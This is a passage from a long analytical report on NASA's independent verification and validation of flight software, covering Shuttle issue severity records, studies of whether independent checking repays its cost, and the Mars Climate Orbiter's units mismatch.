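The checkers gave each issue a severity from 1 to 5 according to its worst consequence.

| Severity | What the problem could do | Issues logged | Still open in mid-1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause loss of control, an explosion or another hazard | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | Stop the mission from meeting its objectives, such as launching or releasing a satellite | 7 | 0 |
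| 3 | Affect something the crew can see, without threatening safety or the mission | 139 | 59 |
| 4 | Break a requirement in a minor way that the crew can't see, or leave an error in the paperwork | 380 | 138 |
| 5 | Break a programming standard or make the code harder to maintain | 233 | 113 |
| Total | | 777 | 312 |

If the invented spacecraft's engine valve closed when the crew needed the engine to burn, the issue would rank 1 on this scale. A document that still listed the valve's old timeout would rank 4. Almost four fifths of the Shuttle issues were in the two mildest ranks.

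The severity 3 row also contains some issues with potentially catastrophic effects. If a severity 1 or 2 problem could occur only outside the software's normal operating environment, the checkers marked it 1N or 2N and generally grouped it with severity 3. This kept attention on the likelier dangers, but it mixed likelihood into a scale meant to measure consequences. As a result, readers can't tell from the published total of 139 how many of those issues could have destroyed a Shuttle. In its April 2026 review of software hazards, NASA noted that many hazards are catastrophic even when they are unlikely, which is a good reason to record severity and likelihood separately.

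### From a logged issue to a signature

The decision about what to do with an issue is its disposition. On the Shuttle there were four main possibilities:

- The checkers and the developer could discuss the issue and agree that there was no error. For example, the code might use a different method from the one in the specification but still give the right answer. The checkers then closed the issue and recorded the reason.
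- If the problem was serious, the developer opened a discrepancy report, its own record of a defect that it had to fix. The checkers closed their issue at that point, and the developer tracked the repair.
- If the problem was real but didn't threaten the current mission, the result was a change request for a later release. Almost half of all issues went this way.
- If the software and its documents disagreed, the issue could stay open until programmers had another reason to change that part of the software. About a third of all issues were documentation errors.

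The board that controlled the Shuttle's software considered each change request along with the other proposals for the next release, and could accept it, reject it or postpone it again.

NASA deliberately delayed minor repairs. Any edit could introduce a new error, and every changed module needed extensive testing, so correcting a misspelled comment might do more harm than good. If a comment in the invented valve controller's code gave the wrong timeout, NASA's approach would be to leave the comment alone until someone had to edit that code for another reason.

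As a result, the number of open issues grew with each release. By mid-1999, 312 of the 773 issues whose status was known were still open, though 251 of these were severity 4 or 5. The closed issues of severity 1 to 3 had stayed open for an average of 284 days. About a quarter of them closed within 10 days, another quarter took more than 420 days, and one took 3,049 days, or more than eight years.

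Zelkowitz and Rus argue that repair time is a poor way to judge the Shuttle's process, though managers often treat a long one as a bad sign. They think it mattered more that the checkers kept track of every issue over many releases. Their argument is convincing for a misspelled comment but weaker for the worst issues, which the checkers were supposed to settle while the release was still in development. Three issues of severity 1 or 2, all in code from before 1988, stayed open for up to 10 years. In code added after the checkers arrived, no issue that severe stayed open for more than one further release.

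Some issues were closed before they were fixed. A serious issue left the checkers' list when it became a discrepancy report, before the developer had repaired anything. So at the end of each release, the checkers reviewed all the discrepancy reports and change requests for open problems that affected safety. They also checked whether the new changes had activated faults in dormant code, which is present in the software but does not run.

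The checkers then signed a Certification of Flight Readiness, which NASA used in deciding whether the mission could fly safely. By signing, they confirmed that they had traced every critical issue from that release to a disposition. Because they had to sign before each flight, the developer couldn't wait for an awkward finding to be forgotten.

### What became of the serious issues

Zelkowitz and Rus looked more closely at the 164 issues of severity 1 to 3.

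| Severity | No change needed | Software corrected | Change planned for later | Question about the developer's tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 54 | 19 | 47 | 19 | 139 |
| Total | 64 | 25 | 55 | 20 | 164 |

Eighty issues, or 49%, led to a correction or a proposed change. Another 64 led to no change, including eight of the 18 the checkers had ranked as potentially catastrophic. A checker that reports only confirmed defects would raise fewer false alarms but would probably also leave some real faults unreported. Some false alarms were useful because they exposed unclear documents, and restating the specification resolved them.

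The last category contains 20 issues in which the checkers couldn't tell whether the developer had tested something. The developer then either ran the test or explained how an existing test already covered it. According to Zelkowitz and Rus, many of these issues, and many of nine similar ones at severity 4, showed that the developer hadn't tested parts of the software enough.

Seven of the severity 1 issues led to changes planned for later, which seems to conflict with the rule that the checkers settle such issues during the current release. Zelkowitz and Rus don't explain this apparent conflict. Perhaps the crew had a safe way around some of these problems, or wouldn't use the affected function on the next flights.

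The study's counts also differ slightly between two tables. The table above has 14 issues of severity 1 or 2 that led to a correction or a planned change, while another table, which separates issues found before release from those found afterward, has 13. Both tables total 80 issues, and the second has one more at severity 3, so Zelkowitz and Rus may have ranked one issue differently in each.

A larger discrepancy concerns severity 2 issues. In *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, an earlier paper on the same records, Zelkowitz and Rus counted four severity 2 issues and 319 open issues, while the tables in the 2004 study show seven and 312. The 2004 study still refers to four severity 2 issues when discussing how long the most serious issues stayed open. None of these differences changes the overall picture, but a difference of three is large when there are so few serious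 issues.

Of the 80 issues that led to changes, the checkers found 47 before release and 33 afterward. Five of the 33 were severity 1. Zelkowitz and Rus think those five would have posed a real risk to a future mission if nobody had found them. However, the software still had up to a year of testing ahead, so the developer or NASA might have found some of the five before flight.

Zelkowitz and Rus also compared the checkers' findings with those of the primary software's developer for the ten releases developed after the checkers arrived. They could link 51 of the checkers' severity 1 to 3 issues to a particular release. The developer found 1,095 defects in the same releases.

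| | Found early | Found late |
|---|---|---|
| Issues from the checkers | 24 | 27 |
| Defects found by the developer | 886 | 209 |
| Checkers' issues as a share of the developer's defects | about 3% | about 13% |

For individual releases, Zelkowitz and Rus put the late share at 15% to almost 25%. The checkers seem to have added most when the developer was finding fewer defects. The comparison is rough because some issues the checkers raised were not defects, and one issue could cover 10 to 20 separate problems from a single inspection. The checkers had also examined only part of the software.

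### The mismatch between the primary and backup software

Zelkowitz and Rus didn't count integration defects. Their closest figure is the 79 issues that affected both the primary and the backup software, about a tenth of the total. Another 459 affected only the primary software, 235 affected only the backup, and they couldn't classify four.

Three of the 79 issues were severity 1, a sixth of all issues at that rank. Another 13 were severity 3, and the rest were milder. These numbers are too small to show that problems shared by both programs were more dangerous than others.

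An issue can affect both programs without being an integration defect. If both contractors worked from the same faulty requirement, each program would be wrong even when tested alone. An integration defect may also be recorded under only one program.

The study's clearest integration problem is of this second kind. Two severity 1 issues from the early 1990s were still open in mid-1999, and both concerned aborts, in which the crew has to cut a mission short. The primary software's requirements covered some abort behavior that the backup's requirements left out, so the two contractors implemented it differently.

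Each program could pass a test against its own requirements, as both companies' units did in the valve example, because the fault was a mismatch between the two. If the primary software failed during an abort and the crew switched to the backup, it might respond differently from the software they had just been using, and they would have little time to work out why.

NASA had separate contractors write the two programs so that a coding mistake in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. This protection requires different code, but both programs still have to meet the crew's needs in an emergency. A checker who compares them must therefore decide which differences are there for safety and which are accidents. This is hard without access to both contractors' requirements.

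Zelkowitz and Rus recorded both abort issues under the backup software alone, so the count of 79 omits the two best examples of integration defects.

The issue records already contained possible solutions, and NASA closed both issues after the researchers collected their data. In their earlier paper, Zelkowitz and Rus say the two were not considered critical for mission operations. That is hard to reconcile with severity 1, which the checkers reserved for problems that could cause loss of control or an explosion. The issues may have been dangerous but very unlikely to occur, in which case the checkers could have marked them 1N. The researchers don't say whether NASA closed them by changing the software, the requirements or the crew's instructions.

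### Did the checkers make the Shuttle safer?

Zelkowitz and Rus consider the drop in severity 1 errors that reached space the strongest sign of success. Nine flew on software from before 1988, and one flew on software from after the checkers arrived, in dormant code that never ran. Severity 1 errors found in released software, whether or not it flew, fell from 14 to three.

Fewer flights can't explain the drop, since NASA flew the Shuttle 25 times before 1988 and more than 60 times between then and mid-1999. A shortage of new code probably can't explain it either, because nine of the later releases changed about 404,000 lines in total, nearly as many as the core contained.

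But the checkers weren't the only thing that changed. NASA had reorganized its safety work after losing Challenger in 1986, and by the 1990s the developers had years of experience with the software. Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge that other improvements in software development might have affected how errors were found, but maintain that independent checking "has definitely had an impact." A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, and NASA had no second Shuttle program without checkers to use as a control.

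The comparison also favors the newer software because engineers had less time to find its errors. By 1999, they had been checking the oldest code for 18 years and the newest for only a year or two. Ten of the severity 1 and 2 issues that the checkers logged after 1988 were in code from before that year. Some errors in the 1990s releases may likewise have surfaced after the study ended.

The study is also inconsistent about how many of the nine early errors ran in flight. Zelkowitz and Rus state in the text that three were in dormant code, which would mean that six ran, but in the chart they label three as "exposed," which would mean that only three ran. None of the later severity 1 errors ran in flight, so the number fell to zero from either six or three.

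The count of severity 1 errors stayed low after the checkers arrived, but a software fault could still disrupt a mission. In 1992, the crew of the shuttle Endeavour had a software problem while approaching an Intelsat communications satellite they had been sent to retrieve. The National Research Council's committee traced the problem to a questionable coding practice, in which programmers had mixed and compared numbers stored with different precision.

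Zelkowitz and Rus offer a second measure, the share of defects found more than 400 days before release. It rose from 71% for the first release after 1988 to 87% for the latest, but unevenly, reaching 92% in the fifth release and falling to 77% in the seventh. The measure is weak evidence of what the checkers themselves found, because dividing the developer's early defects by its total for each release gives almost exactly the same percentages. At most, it suggests that the checkers encouraged the developer to look harder, as the Air Force had claimed of its own checkers in 1993.

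The 14 (or 13) serious issues that led to changes are better evidence than either trend, because each was a specific problem that the checkers raised and the developer or NASA agreed was worth fixing. They show that the developer's own checks had left potentially serious faults in its work, although nobody knows how many would have reached a flight without the checkers. They don't show whether finding the faults was worth the money.

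### The record since 2000

Since the Shuttle study, NASA has published scattered figures for its independent checking, each of which counts something different.

| Work covered | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| All missions, about 2000 to 2006 | 248 | Software flaws that could have cost a mission, according to the program's acting director |
| 15 projects, fiscal 2022 | 26 | High-priority risks that the program closed, 21 of them related to software assurance |
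| Gateway and later Space Reactor-1 Freedom, from 2025 | More than 70 | Issues that one engineer identified |

All three figures are NASA's own, and none separates integration defects from other problems.

The first comes from Bill Jackson, then the program's acting director, who told SpaceNews around 2006 that some of the 248 flaws might also have cost lives. The total averages about 41 flaws a year, and the program was reviewing 25 missions in the year he spoke. His description roughly matches severity 1 and 2 on the Shuttle scale, where 14 of 25 issues led to a correction or a planned change. If Jackson was counting issues as the checkers first ranked them, the number of confirmed defects may have been much smaller.

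SpaceNews also describes one of the flaws, based on documents from the facility. On a Shuttle mission that the checkers couldn't identify publicly, they found a fault in the software meant to restart the spacecraft automatically after a power failure. If it had gone unnoticed, the Shuttle's heat protection system could have faltered and the mission could have failed. The description is too short to establish whether the fault lay within one program or between several.

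The 2022 figure comes from NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*, an announcement of the program's annual highlights, and it counts risks, not defects. On the Artemis missions, NASA treats an unresolved issue as a direct reason to doubt that the software works, and a risk as an assumption that adds uncertainty. A wrong timeout in the valve controller's code would be an issue. Assuming that the data link never delays a message, because nobody had measured it, would be a risk. The 26 also include "internal" risks, some of which may have concerned the program itself and not a spacecraft.

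Fletcher Newell, an engineer in Fairmont, found the more than 70 issues on Gateway and Space Reactor-1 Freedom and was named the program's Engineer of the Year for 2025. NASA says the issues had clear mission impact but doesn't report how severe they were or what was done about them. In early 2026, NASA announced that it was pausing work on Gateway, so some of the issues there may never need repair. Newell also worked on Orion and the Human Landing System, but NASA doesn't say how many issues he found on them.

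The record for the other large programs consists mostly of descriptions:

- On the International Space Station, as on the Shuttle, the checkers were still finding issues well after operations began, according to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*. NASA attributes this to new tools, methods and points of view, and adds that some newly found issues could have had severe consequences, including for the crew.
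- For the James Webb telescope, NASA listed the checkers' work among the highlights of fiscal 2021, and did so again the following year, without giving a number in either announcement.
- For the Space Launch System, the best evidence is the defects that the Fairmont simulator exposed in the code linking the flight software to the computer hardware. These are close to integration defects, but NASA has not published how many there were.
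- For Artemis as a whole, NASA reported in fiscal 2020 that the program had developed new methods for checking complex interactions between systems. That describes the work on integration, not what it found.

NASA does not appear to have published the total number of issues its checkers have found since 2000, or any count of integration defects. It probably has the data for a total, since its software assurance standard requires checkers to record and report measurements of their work. *Security Vulnerability Profiles of Mission Critical Software* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Tyo) examines security problems using issue records from two NASA missions. These include separate sets of the independent checkers' issues for ground and flight software. The facility has also published results of individual projects, such as *Open Source Core Flight System (cFS) Flight Software (FSW) Verification & Validation*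 (Bradbury, 2020), which covers flight software that NASA makes freely available.

Even NASA would have difficulty adding up the internal records. According to its software handbook, severity levels differ between projects, depending on how critical the system is, the danger to people and the money at stake. A severity 2 issue on a small science satellite may not be comparable with one on Orion. In separate guidance, NASA now recommends standard severity levels for defects in all its software, partly to collect consistent figures, but projects may still adapt the definitions.

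Standard levels would make a total more meaningful but wouldn't identify the integration defects. To identify those, checkers would have to record which parts each issue involves, who built them, and whether each part met its own specification. The two Shuttle abort issues would then have appeared in the records as a mismatch between two contractors' software, not just as problems with the backup.

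## Measuring whether independent checking repays its cost

A program manager can't tell from a count of issues whether a checker was worth hiring. Checking repays its cost in money if it saves the developer more work than it causes. It may also prevent an accident, which is much harder to price. Few researchers have compared projects that had a checker with projects that did not. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center completed one such comparison in 1981, and the results were unfavorable to the checkers.

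### The Goddard experiment

Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory studied how working methods affected the satellite support ground software that a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, was writing. The projects were small, averaging eight staff-years and about 57,000 lines of new code.

*Methodology Evaluation*, Page's workshop presentation with data up to November 1981, reports that two of these projects got a separate checking team. The laboratory compared them with two similar projects that had gone into operation about two years earlier. The checkers reviewed the requirements and design, ran their own system tests, and reported every problem without fixing any. Their work took 16% to 18% of the development effort.

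The laboratory hoped to recover some of this because errors cost more to fix the later someone finds them. About 30% of development cost went to system testing and to acceptance testing, the trials that software must pass before it goes into use. If half of that paid for correcting errors, and correcting them one phase earlier cost half as much, a project would save about 7.5% of its development cost. Page defined seven measures and a result for each that would count as success.

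| Measure | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all errors | Half the earlier share | 84% to 90% lower |
| Design errors involving several components, as a share of design errors | Half the earlier share | 26% and 23%, against 23% and 18% earlier |
| Relative cost of correcting an error after acceptance testing began | 20% to 25% lower | About the same |
| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Below the earlier projects, and ideally below the 29% average | 26.6% and 31.1%, both below the earlier projects |
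| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | Half the earlier share | 15.6% and 17.5%, against 18.2% and 23.0% earlier |
| Errors per 1,000 lines in operation | Below the usual 0.5 to 0.6 | Above the usual rate |
| Developers' effort per 1,000 lines | No more than the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

The checkers clearly helped with the requirements, and the developers met few late surprises there. The exact size of the fall in requirements errors is less certain because it is a fall in their share of all errors, and one of the checked projects had about 30% more errors per line than one of the earlier projects. If the number of requirements errors had stayed the same, that difference alone would have lowered their share by about a fifth, which is too little to explain the 84% fall.

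The result for design errors is the most relevant to integration defects. Errors that involved several components often arose at interfaces, and Page had expected even a small team to catch them early, because interfaces get the most attention in design reviews. Their share of the design errors rose slightly. The share would also rise if the checkers had removed many of the simple errors, so the increase doesn't prove that they missed the interface errors, but it doesn't support the hope that a checker will find them either.

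The two projects cost about 85% more per line of code than the earlier pair. This probably overstates the cost of checking, because the earlier pair cost less than usual. Adding the checkers' 17% to the developers' 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines gives about 2.6, roughly 50% above the average for this kind of software. More than half of the increase came from the developers, who lost time dealing with the checkers and with what Page called "some other problems". A budget that includes only the checker's contract would omit the developers' extra time.

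Page blamed part of the result on inexperience. In the laboratory's experience, people make many mistakes with a new method, overcorrect on the second attempt, and learn what suits them on the third. Working conditions were also poor. The developers shared their computers with satellite operations and lost 20% to 40% of their booked time to breakdowns and launch delays. They were already at odds with the people who wrote the requirements, ran the acceptance tests and scheduled the computers, and the checkers became one more adversary. The manager of both teams had twice as many complaints to settle.

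Page still thought that checking could pay for itself on ground software projects of 10 to 12 staff-years and would save money on larger ones, with a checking team of about 15% of the development effort. For flight software, which has to be more reliable, Page put the threshold at five or six staff-years. The experiment didn't test these predictions.

With only four projects from different years, the study was too small to separate the effect of the checkers from differences in staff or difficulty. The checkers worked in a different part of the developers' company, so they were less independent than NASA now requires. A more independent team might have found more errors or caused more friction.

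Page had only five or six months of operating data on the checked projects, compared with 25 and 14 months on the earlier ones. More months could only have added errors, so the shorter period doesn't explain the poor result. In its later paper on the experiment, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, the laboratory again concluded that checking had improved neither the process nor the product "in these cases".

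### Two studies that favored checking

In the late 1990s, researchers at Virginia Tech and NASA's Langley Research Center made a cleaner comparison. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes two groups that developed software from the same requirements, only one of which had independent checkers. The researchers wanted to test a US Army method, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999).

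The group with independent checkers found its errors a full phase earlier and spent half as much effort removing them. Its software also did better in a test of correct operation, and its documents were better. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) adds that, to the researchers' surprise, the development process varied less in this group. It also reports that the other group did its own verification and validation, so the study compared independent checking with in-house checking, not with none.

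The researchers found the differences statistically significant, but with only two groups, a test on the errors within each can't show whether the checkers caused the differences or one group was simply more able. Halving the effort of removing errors also doesn't prove that checking repays its cost. At Goddard, where late error correction took perhaps 15% of a project's cost, halving it would have recovered less than half of what the checkers charged.

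Arthur and Nance took their cost figures from older work. R. O. Lewis estimated in 1992 that checking from the requirements phase through deployment adds 10% to 18% to development cost, with the lower figure for large projects. In a 1981 report for an Air Force research center, J. W. Radatz estimated that checkers who start at coding save 20% to 28% of their own cost, while those who start with the requirements save 92% to 180%, so early checking could more than pay for itself. The Goddard checkers also reviewed the requirements, but their projects became more expensive.

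Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, looked more closely at the value of starting early. They studied Intermetrics' checking of a Shuttle system that updated the I-loads on the day of launch. They extracted 695 errors from 100 of Intermetrics' reports and recorded the phase in which the checkers had found each one.

The developers produced the usual requirements and design documents for five of the system's nine components. The checkers had few or no such documents to review for the other four until coding began.

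| Phase in which the checkers found the error | Five components with full documents (170 errors) | Four components without them (525 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 29% | 11% |
| Preliminary design | 22% | Under 1% |
| Detailed design | 36% | 14% |
| Coding and unit testing | 12% | 71% |
| Integration and system testing | 0% | 3% |

In components where checkers had the documents, they found 88% of their errors before coding, compared with 25% in the other components. A gap is close to inevitable, since checkers can't find errors in documents that don't exist, but it allows a rough estimate of the value of early access. Neal and colleagues quote the software economist Barry Boehm's estimate that on large projects a correction costs 5, 10, 20 and 40 times as much in successive later phases as in the requirements phase. On that scale, the average error cost 7.5 units to fix in the well-documented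 components and about 17 in the others. The real gap is probably smaller, because some errors found during coding were coding mistakes that nobody could have caught earlier.

Neal and colleagues accepted the hypothesis that checking had reduced the project's cost, although they had no cost data and relied on earlier studies for the savings. They also didn't rank the errors by severity or allow for the size of the components, one of which produced almost half of the errors.

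They took the small number of errors found in integration and system testing as a sign that few remained. But they had no records from operation, and they had counted only the errors the checkers reported, so the developers may have found others during that testing. The Intermetrics manager who assigned the reports to phases had also written many of them, and McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics.

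### Issues per hour in Europe

The most specific European figures come from Critical Software, a Portuguese company that sells independent checking. *Independent Test Verification*, by its employees Silva and Lopes, analyzes the company's work on 11 aerospace systems. The checkers only reviewed tests that other companies had written, to see whether the tests covered the requirements and whether the recorded results were sound. To keep the checkers independent, the customers allowed no technical contact between them and the test suppliers.

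The checkers logged 535 issues in about 2,300 hours, or roughly one every four hours. They rated 117 of these (22%) as major, meaning that the issue threatened the system or that important information was missing. The customers accepted more than 75% of the issues. On average, the checkers spent less than six hours per accepted issue and about 20 hours per major issue, including any major issues that the customers rejected.

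Silva and Lopes expected a lower number because every supplier had more than ten years' experience with safety-critical software. On all 11 systems, the suppliers had left some requirements untested and tested others only in part. The most useful findings came from functional tests, which compare the software's behavior with its requirements. Problems with unit and integration tests were generally less serious.

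The biggest system, with about 450,000 lines of code, accounted for 333 of the 535 issues. Without it, the checkers' average would have been about 0.18 issues per test instead of 0.38. The customers didn't allow the company to describe specific problems, so an outsider can't judge how many of the major ones would have mattered in flight.

Independent verification and validation is usually called independent software verification and validation (ISVV) in Europe. *10 Years of ISVV* (Silva and Lopes, 2012) reports the hours spent, the issues found at each severity, and the customers' acceptance rate over a decade of these projects in several industries. Their *Overview of 10 Years of ISVV Findings in Safety-Critical Systems* (2012) covers the space projects and the main types of problem. All the data come from one company, Critical Software, so they don't describe the European industry as a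 whole.

Issues per hour is useful for planning a contract but a poor measure of what the checking is worth. The rate rises when the developer's work is bad or the checkers log trivial problems, and it falls if developers become more careful because they know someone will check. The National Research Council's committee similarly warned that the number of discrepancies is not the only measure of a checker's success.

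### The claim of 83 dollars for every dollar

In a report on its work in 2006, the Fairmont facility made the far more ambitious claim that $19 million of checking had reduced the risk of software rework by $1.6 billion in that year alone. That would be close to a tenth of NASA's budget, and $83 for every dollar spent.

The calculation went as follows:

1. The facility counted 2,239 severe issues that its checkers had found on the Shuttle and other missions over several years.
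2. It gave each issue a weight, which was the number of times more expensive the fix would have been in operation than in the phase when the checkers found the issue. An issue found in the requirements got a weight of 200.
3. The 794 requirements issues therefore contributed 158,800 points, and the total for all phases was 186,505.
4. Dividing 186,505 by 2,239 gave an average weight of 83.
5. Multiplying 83 by the $19 million budget gave about $1.6 billion.

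The worst mistake is in the last step, where the facility multiplied the 83 by the checkers' budget. The 83 compares the cost of fixing an issue late with the cost of fixing it early, so it should have been multiplied by the cost of the early fixes. The checkers' budget pays for finding issues, and the calculation leaves out what developers spend fixing them. If an early fix cost $1,000 on average, the method would give savings of about $184 million, spread over all the years in which the checkers logged the issues. If it cost $100, the savings would be about $18 million.

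Averaging the ratios is also misleading. Suppose one issue costs $1 to fix now, another costs $20, and either would cost $200 to fix in operation. The ratios are 200 and 10, which average 105. But fixing both now costs $21 and fixing both later costs $400, which is only about 19 times as much. Comparing total costs in the same way reduces the facility's 83 to at most 28, even if all of its weights are right.

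The weights depend on the assumption that every issue would have gone unnoticed until the software was in use. If the developers had found a requirements issue during design, fixing it would have cost about five times as much as an immediate fix, not 200 times. Hunt (2012), a consultant, notes in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* that most estimates of this kind rely on the same assumption, but he still concludes that checking is worth its cost.

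The facility also treated every issue as a defect, although many of the serious Shuttle issues that Zelkowitz and Rus examined had led to no change. The $19 million covered only staff, not the building, whose running costs the NASA Office of Inspector General later criticized.

Other estimates are lower but not much more reliable. Hunt cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns of 1.5 to 12, but its team couldn't identify a common method of calculating them, and even a single method gave results that varied from case to case. Hunt also reports that companies guard their methods for estimating the price of checking, and that they then guess.

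### What a defensible estimate needs

Hunt calculates when independent checking breaks even. Hunt puts the developer's own testing at 30% of the development cost and assumes that independent checking costs the same. Hunt also assumes that fixing a defect after delivery costs as much as writing 100 lines of code. For every 1,000 lines, checking then costs as much as writing 300 lines, so it has to prevent three defects from reaching users to break even.

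Hunt assumes that developers deliver 7 to 10 defects per 1,000 lines, which makes checking look well worth its cost. But the Goddard projects typically had only 0.5 to 0.6 errors per 1,000 lines in operation. Even at Goddard's lower price of about 17%, the checkers would have needed to prevent 1.7 errors per 1,000 lines to break even, about three times as many as there were to find. By this formula, the fewer defects developers deliver, the harder it is for checking to repay its cost.

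Page's data support the idea that late corrections cost more. Correcting an error in operation took roughly 7 to 10 times as much effort as correcting one during coding. Hunt's rule of thumb also gives a factor of 10 between testing and operation. The larger factors of 100 or 200 use the requirements phase as their baseline, and Page's laboratory kept no formal record of errors found that early.

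A sound estimate would combine:

- the number of confirmed defects that the checkers found, not the number of issues
- when the developer would have found each defect without them
- the cost of fixing it then and the cost of fixing it now
- the full cost of checking, including buildings and the developers' time

The figures in this example are invented. A spacecraft's software costs $40 million to develop. Independent checkers cost $6 million and take up $2 million of the developers' time, for a total of $8 million. They log 400 issues, and the developers confirm 200 defects, each of which costs $5,000 to fix immediately. Without the checkers, the developers would have fixed each defect later, for $25,000 if they found it in their own final tests or $150,000 if it reached operation.

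| Defects that would have reached operation | Saved by fixing all 200 early | Gain or loss per dollar of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $29.0 million | Gain of $2.63 |
| 40 | $9.0 million | Gain of $0.13 |
| 20 | $6.5 million | Loss of $0.19 |

In the middle row, for example, the checkers save $145,000 on each of 40 defects and $20,000 on each of the other 160. The rows differ only in how many defects the developers would have missed, which nobody can observe directly once the checkers have reported them. The estimates Hunt describes use the assumption in the top row.

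A program could measure this number on a few low-risk components. The checkers would keep their findings sealed until the developers had finished testing, then count how many of their defects the developers had also found unaided. Some fixes would come late, but the program would learn what its checkers add. Neal and colleagues similarly recommended that researchers design such studies at the start of a project instead of relying on data that somebody happened to collect.

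The Shuttle records give a partial answer, because the developer had evidently missed the 33 serious problems that the checkers found after delivery.

The possibility of an accident can change the result. If losing the spacecraft would cost $500 million, reducing the chance of loss by 0.3 percentage points is worth $1.5 million, enough to offset the loss in the bottom row. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and the $500 million doesn't include the lives of a crew.

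### Which projects repay it

The evidence suggests that independent checking does not save money on small ground software with a short working life. At Goddard, Page estimated that maintenance cost only about 15% as much as development. Before the experiment, the laboratory expected checking to cost about 25% of development, including the developers' time. Eliminating maintenance entirely would have saved 15%, and the laboratory hoped to save another 7.5% in late testing, which together is still less than the expected cost of checking. Checking was therefore unlikely to pay for itself unless it also saved a good deal during coding.

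For software that stays in use for decades, lower maintenance costs could repay the cost of checking. Arthur and Nance report that maintenance typically accounts for 60% to 80% of a product's lifetime cost. At 60%, maintenance costs one and a half times as much as development, so checking that adds 18% to the development cost would need to reduce maintenance costs by only 12% to pay for itself. The software's expected life may therefore matter as much as its size. None of these studies followed a checked project long enough to find out whether maintenance costs fall by that much.

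Checking is probably also more worthwhile on larger projects, because its relative cost falls. It took 16% to 18% of development effort on the small Goddard projects and at most about 3% of annual flight software spending on the Shuttle, where the outside checkers examined only part of the code. Page's prediction that checking starts to save money above 10 to 12 staff-years is consistent with this, but Page's only two trials had lost money.

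For software that can kill people or destroy a mission, the best evidence for independent checking is the serious defects that checkers found after others had missed them, as on the Shuttle. These findings can justify the expense without proof of savings, and Hunt concedes that independent checking is more about safety than cost. A manager has little evidence for promising savings as well. The two comparisons of projects with and without independent checkers covered four small ground systems and two development groups, and the newer one dates from the late 1990s.

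## What independent checkers miss

A dangerous fault can remain in a system even after a competent independent check. The checker's assignment may not have covered the faulty part, or a supplier may have withheld code or a simulator. The checker may have started after the developers had settled the design, or may have shared their mistaken assumption. It may also have found the fault and warned a manager who went ahead anyway.

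Each of these calls for a different remedy, but accident reports often leave out the information needed to tell them apart. Investigators ask why the spacecraft failed and may say little about what its independent checker examined. This is true of the reports on the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999, and on Boeing's Starliner crew capsule.

### Signs of each kind of miss

A checker's findings don't show faults outside its assignment, so identifying what it could have missed requires the plan that lists what it would examine. The National Research Council's committee thought that a program with tight deadlines and large software changes should widen its independent checking, whatever the cost, but observed that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it instead. TDRS-K, a satellite that had a gyro fault after a decision not to fund independent checking, fits that pattern.

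Blocked access usually shows up as delay. NASA's software handbook advises the teams that monitor a developer's hired checker to watch for an analysis that keeps falling behind schedule, or a checker that keeps asking for the same documents.

Independent checkers' findings are most useful while developers are still working on the document being checked, but they can arrive too late. On the Space Station, the developers had already fixed the overlapping rules in a new draft before the researchers finished analyzing them.

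When checkers and developers share a mistaken assumption, there may be no sign of it before the software fails. Their results agree, and everyone takes the agreement as evidence that the software works.

Ignored warnings leave the clearest record. In an illustration from NASA's handbook, a checker raises issues steadily through 2018, but by the end of the year the developer has resolved only a third of them, leaving 20 open with a critical design review due in February. One possible cause is that developers typically assign one employee to receive the findings on top of other duties. If that person doesn't pass them on, senior managers may learn of the backlog very late.

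### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it and ran its daily operations from Denver.

The orbiter used spinning flywheels to control where it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel gradually sped up the wheels, so the spacecraft had to fire small thrusters to slow them. Each firing also nudged it slightly off course. A program on the ground estimated the size of every nudge and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

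According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required that file to be in newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each push by that factor. For example, it would have read a push of 10 pound-seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

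Like the fault in the hypothetical engine valve, this one lay at an interface. It was easier to catch because the Mars program broke a written specification, whereas both valve builders had met theirs. A checker with the specification and a sample file could have found the error by verification alone.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect of sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The errors accumulated over the nine-month flight.

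The last planned course correction, on September 15, 1999, aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometers above Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as about 80 kilometers. It came within about 57 kilometers on September 23, and NASA permanently lost contact with it.

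The board wrote only one sentence about independent checking, saying it was "not clear" that anyone had independently verified and validated the ground software. The board also found that the project had apparently not tested that software from end to end, and had checked some ground interfaces incompletely or without enough rigor.

According to Aviation Week's *NASA LACKS IV&V*, NASA's inspector general found in 2000 that neither the orbiter nor the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, had been independently checked, because money was tight. Aviation Week's *SOFTWARE DEVELOPMENT* reports that the inspector general also criticized NASA for not properly using its own independent checkers.

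If that account is right, the independent checker was given nothing to review, so it reported nothing. The loss is therefore weak evidence of how skilled the staff in Fairmont were.

Even with enough money, the orbiter's managers might have had no duty to ask for an independent checker, because of a gap in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's contract that the NASA Office of Inspector General criticized in 2003.

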